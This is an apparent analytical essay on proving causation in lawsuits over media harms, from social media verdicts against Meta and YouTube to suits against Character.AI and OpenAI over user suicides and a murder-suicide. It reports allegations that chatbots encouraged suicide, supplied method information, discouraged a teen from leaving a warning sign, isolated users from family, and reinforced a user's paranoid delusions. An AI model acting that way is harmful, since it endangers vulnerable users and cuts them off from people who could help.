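Researchers need to measure self-harm, hospital visits and deaths. A volunteer's mood after ten minutes with a chatbot is only an indirect measure of harm, like the noise blasts used to measure aggression in video game experiments. Serious outcomes are rare, so the studies have to be large. Researchers should also publish their plans in advance, particularly for chatbots, because saved conversations can be scored in even more ways than noise blasts. And they should look for differences in use that users did not choose, such as those that arise when a company changes or withdraws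 a model on a particular date.

The findings about games apply much less well to chatbots. The game suits were about violence to other people, while most of the chatbot suits are about users who harmed themselves. We can infer little about self-harm from evidence that assaults did not rise when a game came out, because self-harm has different causes and may itself be affected by publicity about suicide. The legal question is also different. Boggs and Babcock were both reluctant to hold a company liable for somebody else's crime against a stranger, and that reason doesn't apply when the person who died was the company's own user. The company can still argue that suicide is a superseding cause.

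## Social media cases that reached juries

Thousands of young Americans and their families have sued the companies behind Instagram, YouTube, TikTok and Snapchat, alleging that the platforms addicted them as children and damaged their mental health. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury decided one of these suits in the user's favour. None of the families who sued over songs or games had won such a verdict. The social media plaintiffs got further partly because they blamed the platforms' design rather than what people posted there.

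### Blaming the design

A suit over posts would have faced two legal obstacles. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal law, protects internet companies from liability for what other people post. The First Amendment protects most posts and often protects a company's choices about how to arrange them.

The plaintiffs therefore blamed features that work the same way regardless of content. Infinite scroll keeps adding posts to a feed, autoplay starts the next video automatically, and notifications prompt users to return. In September 2025, Judge Carolyn Kuhl of the Los Angeles County Superior Court, who oversees the California suits, restated her rule that Section 230 protects a company's decision to publish a post or leave it up. Under the same rule, a jury can still hold the company liable if it designed the platform carelessly and the design was a substantial factor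 in the injury.

The companies objected that nobody can separate design from content, since a blank screen would not keep a child awake. Kuhl replied that this showed only that the posts may be a but-for cause of the harm, and that the feature that kept the child looking at them may be one too. She admitted that jurors would find it hard to award damages only for the harm done by the design. She compared their task to that of jurors in a suit by a depressed employee who was unfairly fired while going through a divorce.

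Kuhl was less convincing when she wrote that studies not focused on particular content tended to suggest that design was to blame. Researchers who record only hours of use cannot tell whether the scrolling or the posts caused the harm.

### What an expert may tell a jury

The plaintiffs offered eleven experts on general causation, and the companies asked Kuhl to exclude them all. She ruled on 22 September 2025 that ten could testify. Under *Sargon Enterprises v. University of Southern California*, a 2012 California Supreme Court decision, the state's judges must exclude expert opinions based on unreliable material, on reasons the material does not support, or on speculation. They may not choose between competing experts or settle a scientific controversy. An expert only has to reason as rigorously in court as specialists in the field normally do.

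Kuhl drew mainly on *Garner v. BNSF Railway Co.* (2024). A railway worker had died of non-Hodgkin's lymphoma, and his son blamed diesel exhaust. The trial judge excluded three experts because no study had linked exhaust to that cancer. An appeals court reversed the decision, holding that experts do not need a published study that reaches their exact conclusion. Population studies find associations, and deciding whether an association is causal takes informed judgement.

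One of the *Garner* experts, Dr. Salmon, estimated that exposure to exhaust like the father's would cause between 2,864 and 3,875 extra cancers per million people. About 2% of Americans develop non-Hodgkin's lymphoma, so even if all the extra cancers were of that type, exhaust would account for only about one in six cases among exposed workers. A court's decision to admit such an opinion therefore does little to settle a case, because a jury would still need other evidence to find that exhaust had probably caused the father's illness.

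The companies preferred *Onglyza Product Cases* (2023), in which patients blamed two diabetes drugs for heart failure. The patients' expert relied on a randomized trial that found more hospital admissions for heart failure among people taking the drug. The researchers had tested several outcomes and warned that this finding might be a false positive. The expert admitted that it could be chance but still treated it as proof. He left out human studies that had found no such link and used animal studies he was not qualified to analyse. The appeals court upheld the exclusion of his testimony.

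A randomized trial is usually stronger evidence of cause than the kind of studies available in *Garner*. The *Onglyza* expert failed because he ignored contrary research and went beyond the trial's stated conclusions. Kuhl thought the social media experts also had to be judged individually, by their reasoning.

*Garner* also argues that "the first several victims of a new toxic tort", meaning an injury from a harmful substance, should not lose their day in court because the medical literature is unfinished. This is a strong fairness argument, because research on a new product can take longer than the law gives people to sue. In Orben's account of technology panics, the science also arrives too late. But the passage assumes that the literature "will eventually show the connection", which nobody can know in advance. With violent games, better research made the apparent effect smaller. The argument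 therefore supports letting a jury hear a claim without giving a reason to believe it.

### The nine Bradford Hill considerations

Gary Goldfield, one of the experts Kuhl admitted, reviewed five years of research and applied the Bradford Hill considerations, which epidemiologists use to judge whether an association is causal. The English statistician Austin Bradford Hill set them out in 1965, after helping to show that smoking causes lung cancer.

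- **Strength:** how large the association is. Heavy smokers developed lung cancer at some twenty times the rate of non-smokers, and few other differences between the groups could explain so large a gap.
- **Consistency:** whether different researchers find the association in different places and with different methods.
- **Specificity:** whether the exposure goes with one particular harm. An exposure that seems to go with every kind of trouble may only be a sign of a difficult life.
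- **Temporality:** whether the exposure came before the harm.
- **Biological gradient:** whether more exposure goes with more harm.
- **Plausibility:** whether there is a believable mechanism.
- **Coherence:** whether a causal explanation fits the other known facts about the illness, such as when and where it became more common.
- **Experiment:** whether changing the exposure changes the outcome.
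- **Analogy:** whether something similar is known to cause similar harm.

Of Hill's nine criteria, only temporality is required, because a cause cannot come after its effect. Hill said that none of the nine could establish alone whether one thing causes another, and he did not mean them to be added up into a score, so two experts can apply all nine to the same studies and disagree.

Goldfield concluded that the platforms cause or contribute to mental harm in young people. He argued in part that such an effect is plausible, citing brain scans in which "likes" activated areas involved in reward, though he acknowledged that this research was in its infancy and that journals might be neglecting negative results.

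The companies complained that Goldfield had lumped together all the platforms and all the mental harms. A federal judge in New York had criticized experts for something similar in suits that blamed the painkiller acetaminophen for autism and attention deficit disorder. Kuhl answered that the social media plaintiffs alleged many kinds of harm, and that the companies were objecting to Goldfield's conclusions, not his method. Their objection is still a good scientific criticism, because evidence that Instagram contributes to eating disorders would not show that YouTube contributes to depression. Kuhl did stop Goldfield from telling jurors what the companies knew or should have known.

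### K.G.M.'s case

A young woman identified in court papers as K.G.M. brought the first suit to reach a Los Angeles jury. On 5 November 2025, the Los Angeles County Superior Court denied the companies summary judgment, which would have ended her case without a trial. To get it, they had to show that there was no factual dispute for a jury to decide. K.G.M. had testified that infinite scroll harmed her and that YouTube's autoplay contributed to her addiction. Her mother had testified that she would never have given her daughter a phone if she had known about the dangers.

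Meta, which owns Instagram, pointed out that K.G.M. chose Instagram over Facebook because she liked what she saw there. Kuhl thought this might explain why K.G.M. started using it, but there was also evidence that the way Instagram "interacted with K.G.M. over time" had contributed to her injury. In *McCollum*, the suit over Ozzy Osbourne's songs, the court had stressed that a record does not interact with a listener this way. Kuhl also rejected the First Amendment defense, reasoning that an endless feed, unlike an editor's selection of articles, affects how people use a platform regardless of what the feed contains.

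K.G.M.'s testimony about what she did and how she felt was enough to get her case to a jury, but it is weak evidence of cause because she could not observe how she would have felt without Instagram.

TikTok and Snap, the owner of Snapchat, settled before the trial, which left Meta and YouTube as defendants. *Instagram and YouTube found liable in landmark social media addiction trial* (Huamani and Ortutay, 2026) reports that K.G.M., by then 20, had started using YouTube at 6 and Instagram at 9. She told the jury that as a child she was on social media "all day long". The jurors had to ignore the content of the posts and videos. They needed to find only that the companies' negligence was a substantial factor in the harm, not that the platforms were the main cause of her troubles.

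Meta argued that K.G.M. was unwell for other reasons. Its lawyers pointed to her turbulent home life, and the company said that none of her therapists had identified social media as the cause. This evidence deserved some weight, since a troubled home could explain both her distress and the hours she spent online. But a troubled home could also have made her more vulnerable to the platform, and therapists can treat a patient without working out how much each influence contributed.

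YouTube argued that it is a video service, more like television than social media, and that K.G.M. had used it less as she grew older. According to its data, she watched an average of about one minute a day of YouTube Shorts, the part of the site with infinite scroll. This is strong evidence against any claim that Shorts addicted her. However, the figure does not cover her earliest years on YouTube, because Shorts launched in 2020, and it does not measure the effect of autoplay. Both companies also pointed to the tools they offer for limiting use.

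On 25 March 2026, after more than 40 hours of deliberation, the jury found Meta and YouTube liable. It awarded K.G.M. $3 million in compensation and $3 million in punitive damages. Meta's share of the total was 70%, or $4.2 million, and YouTube's was 30%, or $1.8 million.

### Appeals and settlements

Kuhl refused in early June to overturn the verdict or order a new trial, according to ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026). Meta appealed in July, arguing that teenage mental health "cannot be linked to a single app". YouTube appealed the following week, according to ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026). Throughout the trial, both companies had questioned whether the evidence included content that Section 230 protects. If the higher courts decide it did, they could reverse the verdict without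 considering whether Instagram harmed K.G.M.

One day before the Los Angeles verdict, a New Mexico jury found that Meta's platforms harmed children's mental health and safety, and set a penalty of $375 million. Meta said it would appeal. The state had sued under its consumer protection law, so, unlike K.G.M., it did not have to trace one child's illness to the platforms.

Other states took Meta to a federal court in Oakland, where Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers oversees the federal social media cases. The states claimed that Meta had deliberately built addictive features, hidden their dangers from the public and collected data on children under 13 without their parents' consent, according to Associated Press' *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026). The trial opened in August 2026 and lasted about a week. On 26 August Meta agreed to pay $17 billion to settle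 claims by 47 states, and Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms* reports that Gonzalez Rogers approved the deal the same day.

The second Los Angeles trial also ended early. Its plaintiffs were two teenagers who blamed the platforms for depression, anxiety and eating disorders. TikTok and YouTube had settled beforehand. Meta settled during jury selection in late October and Snap on 2 November, according to Reuters' *Snap settles with two teens during trial* (2026). K.G.M.'s is therefore the only Los Angeles suit in which a jury has decided what caused a user's injuries.

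These settlements are weak evidence about harm. A company may pay because it expects to lose, because a trial would expose its internal documents, or because the possible penalties are enormous. Meta had told the Oakland court that penalties there could reach $1.4 trillion, although legal experts doubted that figure.

The Oakland settlement may eventually produce better evidence than the trial would have. Meta agreed to cap the time children spend on Instagram and Facebook each day, stop notifications during school hours and limit features such as "like" counts. Researchers could compare children's health before and after the changes, much as economists used the release dates of violent games. They would need a comparison group, perhaps in a country without the changes, and could not easily tell which change had caused any difference.

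### What research on social media has found

Researchers disagree about whether social media harms teenagers, but most of their estimates of the average effect are small. Orben and Przybylski (2019) analysed surveys of more than 350,000 adolescents and found that use of digital technology explained at most 0.4% of the variation in their well-being, a correlation of about 0.06. Twenge, Haidt and colleagues (2022) reanalysed the same surveys, looking at social media alone and at girls separately, and found associations of roughly 0.1 to 0.2 for girls. The plaintiffs in Los Angeles later proposed Twenge as one of their eleven experts.

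The larger figures show that an average across all screens and all teenagers can hide a stronger association in one group. But surveys taken at a single time cannot rule out self-selection.

Studies that follow children over time have given conflicting answers. Nagata and colleagues (2025) followed nearly 12,000 American children from the age of 9 or 10. When a child's social media use rose above that child's own average, depressive symptoms tended to be slightly higher a year later, with standardized effects of 0.07 to 0.09. More depressive symptoms did not predict more use later. This is evidence about which came first, and comparing children with themselves removes the influence of anything that stays constant, such as genes, but not of new troubles that increase both use and distress. Cheng and colleagues (2025), at the University of Manchester, followed about 25,000 pupils aged 11 to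 14 and found no sign that heavier use led to more anxiety or depression the next year.

Experiments come closer to showing cause. Allcott and colleagues (2020) paid Americans to leave Facebook for four weeks, which improved their well-being by about 0.09 of a standard deviation. A much larger experiment by Allcott and colleagues (2025) compared people who left Facebook or Instagram for the six weeks before the 2020 presidential election with people who left for only the first week. Staying off for all six weeks improved emotional state by 0.06 of a standard deviation for Facebook users and 0.04 for Instagram users. Both experiments studied adults, and leaving a platform for weeks cannot undo or reproduce years of use in childhood.

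Ferguson (2024) pooled 27 experiments on social media and found an average effect of about 0.09, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Jonathan Haidt and Zach Rausch objected that the analysis combined brief breaks with longer ones. If people feel worse for the first few days without a habit, a short experiment could miss a later benefit. The objection is reasonable, but it makes the theory harder to disprove unless researchers say beforehand how long they expect people to feel worse.

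The best natural experiment comes from Facebook's rollout to American colleges, which began in 2004 and reached them one after another. Braghieri, Levy and Makarin (2022) compared students at colleges that already had Facebook with students at colleges that did not yet have it. Its arrival worsened an index of mental health by about 0.085 of a standard deviation. Students did not choose when their college got access, which largely rules out self-selection. However, Facebook had no infinite scroll in those years, so the study provides little evidence about the features at issue in Los Angeles.

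The US Surgeon General warned in 2023 that there was not enough evidence to call social media safe for children. Later that year, the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine concluded that the research did not show that social media changes adolescents' health at the population level. These statements are compatible because research can fail to show harm without establishing that social media is safe.

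### Why a verdict is not a scientific finding

Most of the studies measured the average effect of using a platform, posts included, but the jury had to decide whether certain features, apart from the posts, had contributed to K.G.M.'s injuries. No experiment has isolated the effect of infinite scroll on a child over ten years, so the jurors had to rely on her history, company documents and experts the two sides had chosen.

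The standard of proof is also lower, since jurors only have to find a claim more likely true than not, and in California nine of twelve jurors are enough for a verdict. The jury does not have to explain its reasoning or estimate the size of an effect, and nobody repeats the trial with new jurors to see whether they agree. Jurors also arrive with opinions. During jury selection in Oakland, no prospective juror would say that Facebook or Instagram was safe for children, according to Law360's *Jury Picked For Meta Social Media Addiction Trial*. A verdict cannot show whether that reluctance reflects good sense, personal experience or years of alarming news.

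However, small average effects do not prove the verdict wrong. Suppose mental health follows a bell curve and a platform worsens everyone's by 0.085 of a standard deviation, the figure from the Facebook study. The number of people more than two standard deviations worse than the original average would rise from about 23 in 1,000 to about 28.

The relative risk in this example is about 1.2, so if we knew nothing else about someone in the worst-off group, the chance that they were there because of the platform would be about 18%, well short of more likely than not. Evidence about K.G.M.'s own life could have raised that figure considerably. The figure also leaves out the possibility that the platforms worsened an illness she would have had anyway. The jury may have been right about her even if most teenagers come to no harm.

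## The chatbot lawsuits and their disputes over cause

Judges have allowed *Garcia*, the suit over Sewell Setzer's death, to go ahead, put a group of California suits against OpenAI under one judge, and ruled that a federal suit over a killing need not wait for a state one. None of those rulings holds a chatbot maker liable or decides what caused a death. By mid-2026 no court had found a defendant liable in the suits still pending against Character.AI, according to OpenClassActions' *Character.AI & Google Settle Teen Chatbot Harm Lawsuits*. The evidence about cause in these cases is therefore mostly allegations, denials and selected messages.

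### *Garcia v. Character Technologies*

In October 2024, about eight months after her son died, Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies (the company behind Character.AI), its founders Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, and Google. Her claims included defective design, negligence, failure to warn and deceptive trade practices.

Character Technologies relied on earlier failed suits in its motion to dismiss. It cited the cases over Ozzy Osbourne's song and Dungeons & Dragons and argued that "the medium makes no difference", Courthouse News reported. AEI's *Free Speech or Culpable Conduct* quotes another passage, in which the company said that courts have consistently used the First Amendment to dismiss such claims "on the pleadings". That is a fair summary of the law, but the dismissals are not evidence that songs and games were harmless.

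Judge Anne Conway of the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida let nearly all the claims proceed in her *Order* (2025), signed on 20 May. At that stage she had to treat Garcia's allegations as true.

On free speech, Conway wrote that the company had to explain how chatbots resemble games and social media, not just say that they do. The Supreme Court protects games because they communicate ideas through characters, dialogue and plot. Conway drew on Justice Barrett's suggestion, in a 2024 social media case, that a company may not be making an expressive choice when it leaves a decision to a language model. She was "not prepared" at that stage to hold that Character.AI's output was speech. But she allowed the company to assert its users' right to receive speech, so it could have renewed the argument later.

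Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, calls this part of the order "clearly, categorically, unambiguously wrong", because speech consists of words strung together. Goldman is persuasive on that narrow point, since a reader can take an idea from a paragraph however it was produced. It is harder to say whose speech a chatbot's output is, and Goldman accepts that Conway could have asked that question.

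Conway also held that the app was a product to the extent that the claims arose from defects in the app rather than ideas expressed in it. Garcia had complained that the app did not confirm users' ages, gave them no way to report problems or exclude indecent content, and made its characters imitate human habits such as stuttering and pausing to type. Conway wrote that the harmful conversations "were only possible because of the alleged design defects".

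That sentence is the closest the order comes to a statement about cause, and it is about the conversations, not the death. It still seems too strong. According to the complaint, the app was rated 12 and over until August 2024, so an age check that enforced the rating would have let Sewell in at 14. The check would have helped only if it had led him to a more restricted version. The human mannerisms are a more plausible cause, because his alleged attachment to a character may have depended on them.

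Goldman also argues that the app can't be separated from its ideas, because nobody can describe the defects without describing what the app does. Judge Kuhl's answer in the social media cases, that a post and the feature displaying it may both be causes, works less well for a chatbot. On Instagram, other people write the posts and Meta designs the feed, whereas Character.AI's model produces both the words and the way the user receives them.

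The company argued that it had no duty to prevent a suicide because it had no special relationship with Sewell. Conway agreed that the company had nothing like the custody a hospital has over a patient. But she found that the defendants had a duty because they had allegedly released an app they knew to be risky and were in a position to control the risk. This resembles the reasoning in *Weirum*, the radio contest case. Conway did not discuss in her order whether suicide is a superseding cause, so that defense remained open.

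A failure-to-warn claim requires its own proof of cause. Garcia alleged that she would have kept her son off the app if she had known of its dangers, and Conway accepted this as enough for the claim to proceed. At a trial, Garcia would also have had to show that a warning would have reached her, even though Sewell was the user. Conway dismissed only the claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress. She held that the alleged conduct was not outrageous enough under Florida law and that it was directed at Sewell, not his mother.

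### Two readings of Sewell Setzer's last messages

Sewell talked mostly to chatbots playing *Game of Thrones* characters, especially Daenerys. According to the complaint, he became withdrawn within a few months and left his basketball team. A therapist who didn't know about Character.AI diagnosed anxiety and a mood disorder and blamed social media. Sewell wrote in his journal that he could not go a day without the character. In their last exchange, he promised to come home to her, then asked what she would say if he could do so right away. The chatbot replied, "please do my sweet king", moments before he died.

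The family's lawyers at Tech Justice Law stress that he died immediately after the character told him to "come home". That emphasis suggests the words were an invitation to die, but they also fit an ordinary romantic role-play in which one character asks another to return, and the reply does not mention death. Goldman says cautiously that Sewell "arguably interpreted" the character's responses as encouragement.

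How an outsider would understand the words matters to whether the company was at fault, because a filter can more easily catch an open reference to suicide than a phrase with a private meaning. Only Sewell's own understanding matters to the question of cause. If he took the reply as an invitation, it could have influenced him even though nobody meant it as one.

The evidence about how he read the phrase is mixed. In an earlier message, which Conway quotes, he told the character he would "keep living and trying to get back to you". Returning to her clearly mattered to him more than it would to a casual player, which supports the family's case. But he also paired getting back to her with staying alive, so the phrase did not always mean death. His attachment may have both protected and endangered him at different times. He may also have made up his mind by the time he asked his last question,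 before the chatbot replied. The messages cannot show what he would have done if the chatbot had answered with alarm.

A second exchange is in dispute. The chatbot asked Sewell whether he had been considering suicide, according to ABA Journal's *Generative artificial intelligence developers face lawsuits over user suicides*. When he gave a reason for hesitating, it replied that this was "not a good reason not to go through with it". The ABA Journal says the reply appeared to normalize or even encourage his feelings. Given Freethink's complaint about selective quotation, a jury would need to read whole conversations, including the replies that discouraged him.

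### Google's role in the Character.AI suits

Shazeer and De Freitas had worked on conversational models at Google. Garcia alleged that the model behind Character.AI was first built there, and that Google declined to release an earlier model on safety grounds and later supplied the start-up with computing power. In 2024 Google agreed to pay $2.7 billion to license the start-up's technology and rehired both founders.

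Conway allowed two theories against Google. One was that it had supplied a component that made the finished app defective. The other was that it had knowingly given Character Technologies substantial help in distributing a dangerous product. Google told the ABA Journal that it had never played a role in designing or managing Character.AI's model or technologies.

Garcia's argument that the app could not have existed without Google's computers shows the limits of the but-for test, because the app also needed electricity, and that is no reason to sue the power company. The alleged warnings from Google's own employees that users might "ascribe too much meaning" to a model's text matter more, because they suggest that Google could foresee the kind of attachment Sewell allegedly formed. But a warning about users in general does not prove that Sewell formed such an attachment. Goldman adds that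 Conway could not consider anything Google or Character Technologies had done since then to reduce the danger.

### Settlement, bankruptcy and the states

On 7 January 2026 the defendants agreed to settle *Garcia*, along with suits in Colorado, New York and Texas, according to the Associated Press (2026). They did not disclose the terms. Conway dismissed the case and gave the parties 90 days to complete the settlement or show good cause to reopen it, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). The following month, lawyers were still arguing over fees from the settlement, which Law360's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc. et al* describes as pending. The settlement meant that no jury would weigh the rival readings of Sewell's messages. It is weak evidence about harm, for the same reasons as Meta's settlement.

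Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026. Its chief executive blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) quotes a court filing that also says AI entertainment had "proven to be costly to develop and grow". Lawsuits evidently contributed to the bankruptcy, but legal costs can bankrupt a company whether or not its product hurt anyone.

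The company proposed to auction its assets, including its models and its users' private conversations. *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data* (Giella, 2026) reports that attorneys general from 41 states and the District of Columbia opposed the sale of the user data. In *Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data*, Jones (2026) urged the court to postpone the auction, then scheduled for 1 December, until it knew how the company had built its models. The objections concern privacy, but the conversations are also the best record of what the chatbots wrote to children, so whoever controls them will influence what families and researchers can find out.

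Kentucky has also filed a complaint against Character.AI. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) reports that a coalition of states cited the complaint in a notice to the bankruptcy court. The states allege that the company marketed the app as harmless entertainment "despite knowing that its chatbots posed serious safety risks". This allegation is mainly about what the company knew and what it told the public. As in New Mexico's case against Meta, a state suing on such grounds might not have to prove what caused any particular death.

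### *Raine v. OpenAI*

Adam Raine died in April 2025, and his parents sued OpenAI that August. The *First Amended Complaint*, by their lawyers at Edelson PC, describes a gradual change in how Adam used ChatGPT. He began using it for homework in September 2024. By late autumn he was confiding in it, and he told it that the thought of suicide calmed him when he was anxious. The chatbot allegedly answered that many anxious people found comfort in such thoughts.

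The complaint alleges that ChatGPT later undermined Adam's relationship with his family. When Adam said he was close only to ChatGPT and his brother, it replied that his brother had "only met the version of you you let him see". From January 2025 it allegedly gave him information about suicide methods, and hours before he died it assessed his preparations. Adam also wrote that he wanted to leave a sign in his room so that someone would find it and try to stop him, and ChatGPT allegedly urged him not to leave it.

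OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Adam's death. In its answer to the complaint, the company says the chatbot directed him to seek help more than 100 times, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). It also says Adam told ChatGPT that he had had risk factors, including recurring suicidal thoughts, for several years before he first used it. OpenAI argues that a full reading of the chats supports its position.

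Both accounts of the messages could be accurate. A chatbot can recommend a helpline in one reply and give dangerous help in the next, so counting the referrals doesn't show how often it gave dangerous help. According to the complaint, Adam was having more than 300 chats a day by April, so 100 referrals over seven months could be a small share of the total. But most of those chats may have been harmless. The important questions are how often ChatGPT recommended help when Adam showed that he was in danger, and what it wrote afterwards.

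Adam's earlier suicidal thoughts make it more likely that he would have been at risk without ChatGPT. By the complaint's own account, he first mentioned suicide before the chatbot allegedly helped him with methods. But someone can have such thoughts for years without acting on them, so they do not explain why he died when he did. He had told ChatGPT that he lived for his family, and the alleged reply about the sign may have deprived them of a chance to step in.

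The parents also blame changes in OpenAI's instructions to the model. They allege that in May 2024 the company replaced a flat refusal to discuss self-harm with guidance to help users "feel heard and understood", and that in February 2025 it removed self-harm from a list of prohibited content. Adam's use then rose steeply, and messages with self-harm language increased tenfold. The timing fits their theory, but a teenager who was getting worse for some other reason would also have written more. OpenAI's records could help settle this, because if the February change was responsible, similar messages should have increased among other users at about the same time.

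### Twelve California cases, many about adults

In February 2026 Judge Stephen Murphy ordered twelve suits against OpenAI, including *Raine*, to be coordinated under one judge. The Superior Court of California's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) contains the order and the lawyers' request for it. OpenAI supported the request, while Adam's parents opposed it. Coordination lets one judge manage the evidence and preliminary motions, but the cases can still be tried separately. Murphy paused all twelve until a judge was assigned, and he did not rule on what caused any of the injuries.

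The request describes the first eight cases.

| Person | Age | Alleged outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Adam Raine | 16 | Died |
| Amaurie Lacey | 17 | Died |
| Zane Shamblin | 23 | Died |
| Joshua Enneking | 26 or 32 (the request gives both) | Died |
| Jacob Irwin | 30 | Delusions and suicidal thoughts |
| Hannah Madden | 32 | Delusions and suicidal thoughts |
| Allan Brooks | 48 | Delusions |
| Joe Ceccanti | 48 | Died |

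Six of the eight were adults. A ninth suit concerns an 83-year-old woman whose adult son killed her. These cases fit poorly with the idea of a media panic, since a gap between generations cannot explain why Jennifer Fox sued over the death of her 48-year-old husband, Joe Ceccanti. The suits that Character.AI settled do fit that idea, because they concerned underage users.

The ages of these eight people show that the dispute is about more than childhood. An age check or an alert to parents would not have helped most of them. But the ages do not show that chatbots are dangerous to adults, or more dangerous to them than to teenagers, because lawyers choose which clients to represent and adults use ChatGPT in huge numbers.

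All eight suits concern the model GPT-4o and injuries in or after April 2025. This cluster could have arisen because one version of the product was unusually harmful, or because the lawyers looked for cases involving one version, which would strengthen their request for coordination. That request gave them a reason to stress what the cases share, and they describe all five deaths in the same words, as the result of "AI-related delusional disorder, suicidal ideation, and death".

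Three of the eight survived and, unlike Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine, can testify about how they understood the chatbot's replies. Their testimony could show that they believed what ChatGPT wrote, but like K.G.M., they cannot know how they would have fared without the product.

### The Soelberg cases

Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself at their home in Connecticut after months of conversations with ChatGPT. Both estates sued OpenAI in December 2025. First County Bank sued for Adams's estate in a California court, and its suit is one of the twelve. Emily Lyons sued for Soelberg's estate in federal court.

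The suits allege that ChatGPT confirmed Soelberg's belief that people were spying on him and trying to kill him, and eventually persuaded him that his mother was one of them. Lyons explicitly makes a but-for claim, that the deaths would not have occurred without his "relationship" with the chatbot. Her complaint also says Soelberg was "more than ready to believe" in the delusional world it described. That helps OpenAI argue that his illness was the cause, but it is compatible with Lyons's claim, because a person who is ready to believe something may still need to hear it before believing it.

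OpenAI asked the federal court to dismiss Lyons's suit or pause it while the state case went ahead. Judge Richard Seeborg refused in 2026, according to Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT*. He reasoned that the state case might not settle the federal one. Whether the chatbot encouraged delusions in a way that caused Adams's death is "not necessarily coextensive" with whether it did so in a way that caused Soelberg's suicide. OpenAI may also have known of one risk and not the other.

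Seeborg was right to separate them. If the messages convinced Soelberg that his mother was an enemy but never mentioned self-harm, they might have caused the killing directly, while the suicide followed from horror at what he had done. Adams's estate must also overcome judges' reluctance, shown in the video game cases, to make a company pay for someone else's crime. But OpenAI may find it harder than the game companies did to argue that it knew nothing about the killer. Its software had exchanged messages with Soelberg for hundreds of hours, according to Lyons, though it is unclear whether anyone at the company read them.

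### Four theories of how a chatbot could contribute

The complaints mix several accounts of what the chatbots did, and each account needs different proof.

The first is **encouragement**, meaning the replies made a user more willing to act. To prove it, a family needs the full conversation, evidence of how the user understood it and some sign that the user was still undecided. As in *Carter*, the strongest evidence would be a change of course. For example, the user might draw back after a discouraging reply and go ahead after an approving one. Without such a change, the chatbot may only have agreed with a decision the user had already made. Sycophancy, which Goldman considers inherent in current models, makes approving replies more likely, but it also means that an approving reply may reflect what the user already thought.

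**Supply of information** is easier to document, because a log records what the chatbot provided and investigators can establish whether the person used it. It is harder to show that a search engine would not have served as well. ChatGPT's alleged help in Adam's final hours is stronger evidence than general facts would be, because it was responding to his own preparations, which a web page could not do. Four of the California suits allege a breach of the state's law against deliberately aiding or encouraging suicide. This will be hard to prove against a company, since *McCollum* required direct participation and OpenAI's staff may not have known that these users were at risk.

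A family that alleges **isolation and dependence** has to show that the chatbot gradually drew the user away from other people, and that one of those people would probably have helped. Withdrawal from friends is a common sign of depression, so the user may have turned to the chatbot because the withdrawal had already begun. Dated evidence can help to show which came first. The chatbot is a plausible cause if a teenager phoned friends every evening until it began to disparage those friends, but an unlikely one if the calls had dwindled months earlier. Sewell allegedly left his basketball team after he started using Character.AI. That order fits the family's theory but does not rule out an illness that started at about the same time. The alleged replies to Adam about his brother and about the sign in his room are more specific evidence.

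The last theory, **failure to intervene**, unlike the others, can't be tested by asking what would have happened without ChatGPT, because then there would have been no chatbot to end the conversation or alert anyone. The family has to show instead that a safer chatbot's response would probably have prevented the death. It also has to overcome the rule that people generally have no duty to rescue one another, perhaps by arguing that the company created the risk, an argument Conway accepted in *Garcia*.

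OpenAI's figure of 100 referrals matters most to this theory. If it is right, ChatGPT did respond to signs of danger, and the parents have to show that something stronger would have worked. An alert to Adam's parents might have worked, because he lived with them and had written that he wanted someone to stop him. Ending the conversation is a less certain remedy. It would have cut off any harmful replies but might also have left him alone while he was still willing to talk.

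## What counts of deaths among users can show

We can't tell from the number of deaths among a chatbot's users whether it is dangerous unless we know how many of those users would have died anyway. Each lawsuit is about one person, but someone who reads about several deaths may conclude from the number alone that the product must be dangerous.

### Stackpole's reply to the campaign against Dungeons & Dragons

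The game designer Michael Stackpole made this argument in 1989 against Patricia Pulling, who had blamed Dungeons & Dragons for her son's death. Stackpole took his figure of 4 million players from Pulling's own book. Since the game came out, the suicide rate among Americans aged 15 to 24 had varied between 11.7 and 12.8 per 100,000 a year. At those rates, 468 to 512 players would die by suicide every year even if the game had no effect. Pulling had listed 125 deaths by 1987, about half of them murders.

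Pulling's list therefore contained about 60 suicides, collected over several years, when nearly 500 would have been expected in a single year. Anyone could compile a similar list for any hobby with 4 million young followers. Some entries were also doubtful. According to Stackpole's *The Pulling Report* (1990), Pulling kept citing cases after the parents had denied any connection with the game.

Stackpole went too far when he wrote that the evidence suggested "just the opposite" of Pulling's claim. The 60 suicides were only the ones that somebody had publicised and linked to the game. Nobody had counted all the players who died by suicide, so nobody could tell whether players did so more or less often than other young people. The rate he used may also have been too high, because many players were younger than 15 and suicide is rarer at that age.

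He also cited evidence that began with suicide attempts rather than with the game. S. Kenneth Schonberg, a New York doctor, had studied more than 700 adolescents who had attempted suicide and found no case in which a role-playing game appeared to be a reason. If such games had been a recognisable reason for even 1% of attempts, he should have found about seven cases. This is fair evidence against a common effect, though he could have missed a rare one.

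### The same calculation for ChatGPT

The lawyers who asked the Superior Court of California to coordinate the suits against OpenAI put ChatGPT's weekly users in the United States at 67.7 million in August 2025. The calculation then takes three steps:

1. About 14 Americans in every 100,000 die by suicide each year.
2. If ChatGPT has no effect and its users are like everyone else, 67.7 million × 14 / 100,000 gives about 9,500 deaths a year among them.
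3. Dividing by 52 gives about 180 deaths a week.

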